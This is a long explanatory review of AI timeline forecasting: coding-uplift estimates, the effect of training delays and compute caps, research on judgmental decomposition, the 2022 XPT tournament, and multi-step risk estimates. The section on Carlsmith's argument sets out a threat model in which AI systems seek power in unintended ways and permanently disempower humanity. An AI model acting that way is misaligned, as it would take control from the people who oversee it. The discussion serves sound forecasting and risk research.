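The amount of effective compute needed for an Automated Coder is hard to estimate. The group used to infer it from time horizons, but it is unclear what time horizon, if any, would be enough to replace a programming staff. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. All three methods gave similar dates.

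Their simplest calculation with coding uplift needs only three numbers. It assumes that the uplift minus 1, which is the part of the speed that AI adds, doubles at regular intervals:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)].

Kokotajlo's best guesses were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months. The amount by which uplift exceeds 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

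The forecast depends heavily on the uplift from AI, for which the evidence is still poor. A METR study measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated their own average uplift at 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, raising the uplift from 1.2 to 4 moves the forecast from May 2029 to September 2027.

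The overall forecasts for the Automated Coder draw on the full model and the forecasters' own judgment. All are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

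Lifland's 90% date is 40 years after Kokotajlo's. Different expectations about regulation can't explain this, because the condition rules out deliberate delay.

In its April update, the group moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's model forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November. Lifland and colleagues responded by forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and giving a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. They acknowledged that their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion about why.

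One dispute over METR's estimate affects how much we should expect a compute limit to slow progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, and that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once this is counted. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling compute alone speeds up progress by about 37%, and doubling labor alone by about 46%. If this is roughly right, Whitfill and colleagues go too far in leaving out AI labor, but limits on compute would still slow progress considerably.

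### Why a six-week delay costs only a few days

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the main training run of its next model by six weeks. The next day, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reported that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the group's model. The group thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

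The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments with the models they already have and use what they learn in the postponed training run. They lose six weeks of help from a somewhat better assistant. A loss of two to three days out of 42 is about 5% to 7% of the research they would otherwise have done in that time.

A delay in using each new model for research has a larger effect. Amodei proposed that every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes limiting compute directly, by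 capping the share used for research that makes AI more capable at 15%. In its example company, that share is 64%.

| Restriction | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
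| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Top-expert-dominating AI | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

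Making AI developers wait 60 days before using a new model for research can delay superintelligence by more than 60 days. Research goes more slowly with the older model, so the next model arrives later and then has its own 60-day wait. In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) argue that this policy and a compute cap would work best together, with the cap slowing research immediately and the wait slowing it in the longer term.

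Tadepalli's formula gives a rough check on the one-year figure. Cutting capabilities research's share of compute from 64% to 15% multiplies the pace of software progress by (15/64)^0.45, or about 0.52. A year's progress would then take nearly two years, which is roughly what Larsen and Dean estimate for an intelligence explosion that would otherwise be about a year away. The check leaves out feedback from better AI, and Larsen and Dean's estimate is also rough.

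Lifland's figures closely match Gould and Bostock's, but this is weaker support because both come from the same model. A variant of that model shows how much its dates depend on a single setting. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, separates the skill of finding results that hold up at large scale from the skill of judging whether they have any real value, and argues that AI will learn the second much more slowly because it is hard to measure. This change moves top-expert-dominating AI from June 2027 to February 2029, a 20-month difference that is longer than any delay in the table. Estimated delays might change less than the dates when such a setting changes, but that needs checking case by case. For example, if AI contributes less to research, waiting to use it also slows research less.

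Lifland's estimates also help to judge whether the November forecast still applies. The forecast assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Anthropic announced a deliberate slowdown 20 days later. But by the group's own figures, the late training run and the 14-day waits delay a superhuman AI researcher by a few weeks at most, so they give someone who accepted the forecast in November little reason to abandon it. A year-long compute cap across the industry would be a stronger reason.

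### Dates that nobody has asked for

All the delays in that table come from models. There seem to be few, if any, published surveys in which experts forecast the date of AGI assuming a pause, an international treaty or a cap on compute. None of the surveys described so far includes such a forecast. The nearest are Karger and colleagues' policy questions, which were about the economy rather than the date of AGI.

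This is a real gap, because models and people are good at different parts of the problem. A modeler can change one input and hold the rest fixed, which avoids Hickman's problem of having to imagine a world that would adopt the policy. Anyone who doubts the model's result can also find the assumption responsible and change it. But the model leaves out much of what would decide whether a real cap worked, such as companies hiding research from the auditors or Chinese developers catching up. It also cannot give the probability that a government will impose a cap.

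People can take all of this into account when they give an overall date, but the date doesn't show how they did it. In the spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The best system at the start of the survey managed an hour and a half. That is about 2.4 doublings short of eight hours, so at METR's old pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach eight hours in September 2027.

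The experts' date is more than two years later than that. They may have expected compute growth to slow, as Whitfill and colleagues do, or they may have distrusted the trend for some other reason. They may also have been too cautious. Their median forecast for the best system at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and before the survey closed METR had already reported a system at 3.1 hours. Asking them to forecast again assuming steady compute growth would help to separate these explanations. If their median moved from 2030 to 2028, expected limits on compute would account for much of the gap.

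LEAP could use the same approach for a cap, asking its panelists for the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 if the leading companies hold capabilities research to 15% of their compute from January 2027, and if they don't. Larsen and Dean's estimate implies that the chance by the end of 2028 with the cap should be close to the chance by the end of 2027 without it. Panelists who expected a much smaller effect could then say whether they expected cheating, foreign competition or research that needs less compute than the model assumes.

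## Do forecasts built from parts match forecasts made directly?

A timeline model calculates a date for advanced AI from estimates of compute, spending and algorithms, whereas most surveys ask for the date directly. Decomposition means splitting a forecast into parts, estimating each separately and combining the results. Researchers have mostly tested it on quantities they could look up.

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, split 151 students at random into two groups. One group directly answered questions such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. The other estimated parts of the answer, such as the population, the share who smoked, and how many cigarettes each smoker smoked per day. The estimates built from parts were significantly more accurate in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in only one.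 On tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of those built from parts. Decomposition made little or no difference to estimates of the number of American families, which students already knew fairly well.

Almost 20 years later, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that splitting a question can also make estimates less accurate. They gave 280 people ten quantities to estimate, either directly or in parts. Here are six of the results.

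| Quantity | Typical error, direct | Typical error, from parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 93-fold | 1.9-fold |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 46-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8-fold | 11-fold |
| US bank failures | 10.5-fold | 19.5-fold |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 4.9-fold | 47-fold |

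As predicted, decomposition helped mainly with very large, unfamiliar numbers. It improved estimates of five of the six large quantities, three of them significantly, but worsened estimates of three of the four small ones. Dividing the error factor of the direct estimates by that of the decomposed ones gives a median improvement of about fourfold on the large quantities. The paper reports a gain of roughly 20-fold because it subtracts one error factor from the other.

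Decomposition did badly on the question about Argentine immigrants because the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole. People disagreed about each part as much as about the total, and the median guess for one part, the US population, was wrong by a factor of nearly two. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (MacGregor, 2001) recommends decomposition only to people who can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole.

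Decomposition may not help even when the parts are easier to estimate. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, told participants the US population and asked for probability distributions instead of single best guesses. Participants said the parts were easier to estimate, but decomposition improved neither the accuracy of their distributions nor their calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match the frequency of being right. MacGregor and Armstrong found that decomposition improved calibration slightly by making people less overconfident, though no more of their answers were close to the truth. People who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, and 11% did. Those who worked from parts expected 33%, and 9% did.

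*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996) reports two experiments that are closer to conditional forecasting. Business students gave probabilities for 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by estimating the probability of a related event and then the probability of the answer given that event. The combined probabilities were more accurate than the direct ones, and more stable when the students repeated the questionnaire. Kleinmuntz and colleagues attribute this to the arithmetic, which averages out random errors and moderates extreme answers. That moderation helps overconfident people answering quiz questions, but it could mislead someone forecasting an event whose probability is close to zero.

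We know much less about real forecasts. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum review, found hardly any tests of whether multiplying probabilities improves yes-or-no forecasts. It suggests that four forecasters could begin to address the problem in under six hours.

### When errors cancel and when they compound

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, worked out how random errors in the parts carry over into the combined probability. A simple version shows what matters. Take again the forecaster who gives continued compute growth a 60% chance, and AGI by 2035 a 50% chance with that growth and 20% without it. Suppose that each of these three answers carries an independent random error of about 10 percentage points. The error in the combined 38% is then about

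√[(0.6 × 10)² + (0.4 × 10)² + ((0.5 − 0.2) × 10)²] = √61, or 7.8 points.

If a direct answer would also have had a 10-point error, decomposition removes about a fifth of it. But if passing optimism shifts both conditional answers in the same direction, the combined error is 10.4 points and decomposition no longer helps. It also doesn't help if the errors are independent but the two conditional answers are 90% and 10%. The result then depends so heavily on the chance of compute growth that an error in that estimate adds more than averaging the two answers removes, and the combined error is about 10.8 points.

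Using more conditions doesn't always improve a forecast, either. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) identifies cases in which splitting a forecast by conditions always helps, never helps, or helps only when the number of conditions is close to the best one.

Shared errors can reduce accuracy more when people multiply the parts. MacGregor and Armstrong give the example of two estimates that are both 20% too high, whose product is 44% too high. Suppose each part is typically wrong by a factor of two, and a direct guess by a factor of ten. If the errors are independent, the product of 11 parts would be about as accurate as the direct guess, but if they all run in the same direction, the product of just four parts would be less accurate.

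### Why listing possibilities changes the answer

People also give different probabilities to the same event when someone describes it in more detail. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events by how much support each brings to mind. If s(A) is the support for description A and s(B) is the support for its alternative, then

judged probability of A = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

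Suppose "natural causes" has a support of 6 as an explanation for a death and "unnatural causes" has 4, so people give natural causes a probability of 60%. Describing natural causes as "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" reminds people of particular illnesses. If that raises the support to 8, the probability rises to 67%, although the event is the same. Listing accidents and murders under unnatural causes would lower the probability of natural causes.

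One explanation is that people take the researcher's list as a hint. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking each person to estimate the percentage of couples who have as many children as the last digit of that person's phone number. Nobody could take a random digit as a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Conversely, people overlook what a list leaves out. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a branching diagram of reasons a car might not start. When the researchers removed several branches, people should have moved the probability of those faults to "all other problems", but they moved far too little of it. Car mechanics made the same mistake.

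A forecaster who lists wars, recessions, chip shortages and new laws will therefore probably give a higher chance of delay to AGI than one who considers "delay" as a whole. Listing several technical routes to AGI should have the opposite effect. Neither answer is automatically better, since a list can correct for forgetfulness or exaggerate whatever is on it. (Multiplying a chain of steps that must all happen raises a different problem.)

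### The 2022 tournament

The best-documented comparison for AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It involved 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and climate (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Over four stages, they refined their own forecasts and then worked in teams that exchanged written arguments. The organizers gave prizes for good explanations and, for questions about the distant future, used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

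Tournament participants forecast the date of the first "advanced AI", a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. They also forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. After the tournament, the institute asked directly about AGI and transformative AI in a survey without teams or rewards. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. It defined transformative AI by its economic effect, with world output in some year exceeding its previous peak by more than 15%.

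| Median answer | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Year of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
| AGI by 2070 (later survey) | 13% | 25% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 (later survey) | 3.75% | 16% |

Only five AI specialists answered the Bostrom question, and nine gave a date for advanced AI. Despite discussion, the spread of the specialists' dates grew by 35% over the tournament, while the spread of superforecasters' dates shrank by 38%.

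The superforecasters' answers look hard to reconcile. Linear interpolation between their 2050 and 2100 forecasts gives about a 42% chance that Bostrom will say by 2070 that AGI exists, roughly three times the 13% they gave when asked about AGI itself. They may have expected Bostrom to use a looser definition, or to be wrong.

### The same forecasters' inputs in two models

The tournament also asked about compute prices, the cost of the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of algorithms. These quantities are among the inputs to a 2020 model that Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, built to forecast when transformative AI will become affordable. Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, using four "biological anchors": the computation in a human brain, in a human lifetime and in the whole of evolution, and the information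 in the genome. Cotra then projected how much compute a developer could buy and how much the amount needed would fall as algorithms improved. The model gives the probability that the available compute will be enough by a given year.

In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar kept Cotra's estimate of the compute needed and replaced the other inputs with the superforecasters' medians.

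| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for compute prices to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

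Hadshar did the same with the Direct Approach, a 2023 model from the research group Epoch AI. It has a similar structure but estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction errors shrink as its size and training data grow. Epoch extrapolated these laws to a model that could write roughly a paper's length of scientific text that a human judge couldn't readily tell from an expert's. The resulting estimate is close to an upper limit, because developers may find a method that needs less compute than imitating human text. Hadshar's version used the tournament's forecasts for spending and algorithms but kept Epoch's hardware prices.

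| Source of the forecast | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model, Cotra's inputs | 46% | | 78% |
| Cotra's model, superforecasters' inputs | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Epoch's model, Epoch's inputs | 70% | 76% | 80% |
| Epoch's model, superforecasters' inputs | 38% | 53% | 66% |
| Superforecasters asked about AGI | | 13% | |
| Superforecasters asked about transformative AI | | 3.75% | 3% |

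The experts' answers show the same pattern. Epoch's model gave a 65% chance by 2070 with their inputs, about four times the 16% they gave when asked directly.

In both models, the forecast for spending growth was the largest source of difference between the superforecasters' results and the modelers'. The second largest was compute prices in Cotra's model and algorithmic progress in Epoch's. If spending doubles every 8.4 years, the largest training run would cost only about $300 million in 2050. Superforecasters who expected slow growth argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets and that data for language models was running short.

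Part of this difference may come from conditioning. Cotra's argument for fast growth assumes that a company has already spent $1 billion on a training run and has the incentive of building a transformative system. The superforecasters gave unconditional forecasts of spending, which include futures in which AI disappoints and nobody wants a bigger model. Someone could believe both that spending will probably stay low and that it would rise sharply if transformative AI came within reach. A model that uses only the first belief will produce too late a date for transformative AI.

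### Were the forecasters incoherent, or did they reject the models?

None of these inputs explains why superforecasters gave 3.75% or 13% when asked directly, because the models' 35% and 53% already include them. The direct answers may have been incoherent, and there is good evidence that some were. The survey had two questions about 15% growth. One used the name "transformative AI" and had a deadline of 2070, and the other left out the name and had a deadline of 2100. The later deadline should get the higher probability, but the superforecasters' median was 3.75% for 2070 and 3% for 2100, and the experts' was 16% for 2070 and 10% for 2100.

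The fact that medians can mislead when combined doesn't explain this result. If everyone answered both questions, some people must have contradicted themselves by giving 2100 a lower chance than 2070, because otherwise the median for 2100 would have been at least as high. Perhaps the name made them think of AI, while the bare growth figure made them think of economic history. Also, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, while 38% agreed that AGI would arise by the end of 2072, a difference that two more years can hardly explain.

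The other possibility is that forecasters rejected the models. Based on their comments during the tournament, Hadshar thinks they probably wouldn't have accepted Cotra's assumptions. They never forecast the compute requirement, and the model is very sensitive to it. The law of total probability limits how likely they could have thought the model was to be right, given their overall forecasts. Suppose a superforecaster thinks that AGI has a 35% chance by 2070 if Cotra's model is right, and *no* chance otherwise. An overall forecast of 13% then implies a 37% chance that the model is right (0.13 / 0.35). Any chance of AGI if the model is wrong would lower that figure. For transformative AI, where the overall forecast is 3.75%, the same calculation gives the model at most an 11% chance of being right.

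A skeptic could defend these low numbers. The model gives the chance that enough compute will be affordable, not that anyone will use it to build a working system. Cotra expected the model's probabilities to be too high over the next few years, when missing datasets, testing or regulation could hold up a system, and too low over the long term, when researchers might have found another path. The question about transformative AI is also harder to satisfy, since AI could do most human work without raising output by 15% in a year. The superforecasters thought AGI more than three times as likely as transformative AI by 2070.

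Most of the gap is probably there because the superforecasters rejected the models and because the definitions differed. The contradictions are a reason to distrust the exact direct figures, but they are too small to explain the difference between 35% and 3.75%. The two models also differ from each other by 18 percentage points for 2070, even with inputs from the same superforecasters. The institute could have learned more by asking for the chance of transformative AI by 2070 if the compute in Cotra's model became affordable by then. An answer near 10% would have shown that superforecasters doubted that compute was enough.

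### How the inputs have fared

The superforecasters' spending forecast soon proved too low. They expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch estimated that the largest run of 2023 had already cost $61 million. If costs grew from there at the rates in the first version of Epoch's model, 34% to 91% a year, they would reach $300 million between 2025 and 2028, more than 20 years earlier than the superforecasters predicted.

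Algorithms also improved faster than the superforecasters expected. Epoch estimated in December 2022 that the compute needed for a given performance at image recognition had been halving every nine months, while the superforecasters had expected it to halve every 1.6 years. Hadshar reports that by 2023 a dollar bought more computation than either Cotra or the superforecasters had forecast, though Cotra's forecast was closer. That result depends on how one measures prices, however. In its own model, Epoch assumes 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2023, which is less than the superforecasters' figure for 2024.

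At least two of the three errors were therefore towards slow progress, and a model compounds errors that run in the same direction. Using the measured inputs instead would move the models' dates earlier and widen the gap with the direct forecasts of 2022. Epoch changed its model's published median from 2036 to 2029 after revising the inputs and fixing some errors, but said that the outputs don't represent its researchers' overall views.

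Direct forecasts have since moved towards the models. In spring 2026, the LEAP superforecasters' answers implied a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. Just over three years earlier, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070. LEAP's definition of AGI doesn't require physical work, so some of the rise comes from the looser definition rather than a change in forecasters' views.

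## Does breaking AI risk into a chain of steps mislead?

Unlike timeline models, estimates of AI risk often multiply the probabilities of events that must all happen before a catastrophe. For three events, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Every probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier events. Nobody disputes the rule for multiplying these probabilities, but many people doubt that forecasters can supply the conditional ones.

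Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith estimates how likely it is that by 2070 AI systems will permanently take power from humanity without anyone having intended it. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

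| Premise (by 2070, given the premises above it) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
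| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, drastically reducing how good the future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. The result is unstable. It ranges from about 1% with low values for every premise to about 40% with high values, and Carlsmith's own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises.

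### Superforecasters' answers to the same premises

Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, later asked a group of them to review the argument and put their own probabilities on each premise. Some were experts in AI. They first answered alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Open Philanthropy paid for the study.

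The superforecasters' medians for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. Grouping the premises shows where they disagreed with Carlsmith.

| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Premises 1–3 | 21% | 42% |
| Premises 4–6, given 1–3 | 25% | 0.5% |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |
| All six, overall answer | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that people will have strong reasons to build powerful AI and that making it safe will be hard, but about 50 times less likely that a catastrophe would follow. Part of the gap is about ethics rather than forecasting, because Carlsmith regards premise 6, that a future run by AI would be bad, as largely an ethical question. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% for that premise with Carlsmith's 95% raises the product of their probabilities only to 0.5%.

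The superforecasters' overall answer was five times the product of their median answers for the six premises. Both figures are estimates of the probability that all six premises are true, so catastrophes outside the chain can't explain the gap. But group medians needn't be consistent with each other, and people may be reluctant to write a number as small as 0.2%. Good Judgment used a better test than multiplying medians: it asked the superforecasters whether the product of their own answers differed from the probability they would have given directly.

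Carlsmith became somewhat more skeptical of the original estimate after the study but didn't move far towards 1%, mainly because Carlsmith found the superforecasters' written arguments unpersuasive. The superforecasters also gave AGI only a 40% chance by 2070, half the chance they gave APS systems. The two answers are compatible because AGI and APS systems are defined differently, but Carlsmith questions whether the difference justifies so large a gap.

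### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, thinks people generally shouldn't make estimates by listing stages and multiplying their probabilities. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists Silver's six stages: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each stage, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

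By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of Silver's six stages. Prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, while Silver's figures implied 25%. *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that a low forecast in August 2015 might still have been reasonable. The more likely mistake was to give a candidate who had already passed four stages only an even chance at each of the last two.

Correcting that mistake still leaves the forecast low. Using 75% for the last two stages together raises the product from 1.6% to 4.7%, so most of the pessimism was about the first four. Even 75% may be too high for a forecast made in August, because traders in the markets knew how Trump had passed the early stages. One surprising nomination can't show that 2% was wrong. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* (2016) criticizes Silver's site for committing itself to the six stages, but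 accepts that in July 2015 Trump might have been "just another flash in the pan".

The stronger case against chains is arithmetical. Suppose a catastrophe takes six steps, and that alignment, the task of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, is equally likely to turn out hard or easy. If it is hard, each step has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 30% chance. Considered alone, every step has a 60% chance, and someone who multiplies six of these gets 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. The correct answer is

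0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ = 26.6%.

The first answer is less than a fifth of the second because every step that happens is evidence that alignment is hard, which makes the next step more likely. The conditional probabilities for the six steps are about 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%. Multiplying them gives 26.6% again, so a chain works for anyone who can imagine having learned that the earlier steps happened. This is hard for a sixth premise about events decades away. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related point about models in which catastrophe happens only if several layers of protection fail. For someone with no evidence either way, the relationships between the layers make catastrophe more likely than it first appears.

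People also avoid extreme probabilities. If ten steps each have a 98% chance, all ten will happen 82% of the time, but a cautious forecaster who writes 90% for each gets 35%. Splitting the same event into more steps makes this worse, so someone who wants an outcome to look unlikely can list more steps.

A chain can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's result is strictly a lower bound because, for example, companies might deploy dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives. An appendix to Carlsmith's report contains a three-premise version that drops the premise about incentives and gives a 35% chance that alignment is much harder. In the longer chain, the chance of both strong incentives and much harder alignment is 80% × 40%, or 32%. The three-point difference implies a 15% chance that alignment is much harder even if strong incentives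 are absent (0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03).

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing alternative routes to an outcome can also mislead, by making the outcome seem too likely. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. A forecaster who is unwilling to go below 10% for any route, and so gives each one 10%, would put that chance at 65%. Reluctance to use extreme probabilities therefore raises the estimate when any one route is enough, although it lowers the estimate when every step is necessary.

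### Soares's objections to Carlsmith

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees that the risk by 2070 is at least 5% but considers that figure much too low. Some of the reasons Soares gives in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* are about the world rather than about breaking the risk into a chain of steps. Soares expects governments and companies to respond so incompetently that they would fail at alignment even if it weren't especially hard, and doesn't expect them to learn much from early accidents.

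Another objection is that premise 5 is close to certain if premise 4 is true. Carlsmith gives premise 5 only 40%, partly because the $1 trillion of damage in premise 4, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of taking over the world. Soares thinks only a narrow range of AI systems would be capable enough to do that much damage but weak enough for people to stop. The superforecasters gave premise 5 only 5%, so this may be the most important disagreement in the chain.

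Soares also objects to the argument's structure. In Carlsmith's version, a catastrophe requires six things to happen, and humanity survives if any one of them fails, whereas Soares thinks survival requires many things to go right. Lifland argues similarly in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith should ask how people might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how they might avoid catastrophe. The choice of framing matters a great deal for anyone who tends to give middling probabilities. If survival requires four achievements with a 70% chance each, the chance of survival is 24% and the risk is 76%.

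Carlsmith had tried to guard against this kind of bias by rewriting the argument in positive terms, as a series of ways things could turn out fine. But these versions have the same structure as the original, since any one of those ways is enough, and Carlsmith deliberately kept the probabilities consistent. So they can't show what someone would have said if they had started from Soares's question.

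The structure of the argument probably isn't the main reason Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates are so far apart, because they still differ by a factor of more than 15 when both use three steps. Soares gives 85% for powerful AI by 2070, 95% for alignment being much harder and 95% for catastrophe given both. These multiply to about 77%, and Soares puts the overall risk higher still. Carlsmith's three-step version has nearly the same premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%.

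### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, applied the same method to a timeline. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer was a director of AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate on new kinds of computer chip and several high finishes in forecasting contests. They define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable human tasks, including physical ones, for $25 an hour or less, and that is already in use on a large scale.

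| Step, given the steps above it | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns jobs faster than humans do | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 90% |
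| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for instance by advising caution | 90% | 95% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression doesn't | 95% | 98% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 41% |

The forecast is unconditional, so its last five rows account for events such as wars and new laws that could derail progress. Multiplied together, they give a 38% chance that nothing derails progress by 2043. Even if that chance were 100%, the first five rows would bring the forecast down to 1.1%, so the result depends mostly on technology and manufacturing.

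Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate the charge of trickery and concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They reply that their steps are generic enough to cover many routes, and that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. They assume, for example, that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's world does. Success can also make later steps less likely. They think a country approaching AGI would frighten its rivals, so they put the chance of a severe war at 40%, with a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline. Their best evidence that the method doesn't always produce tiny numbers is the 41% it gives for 2100, in the last column.

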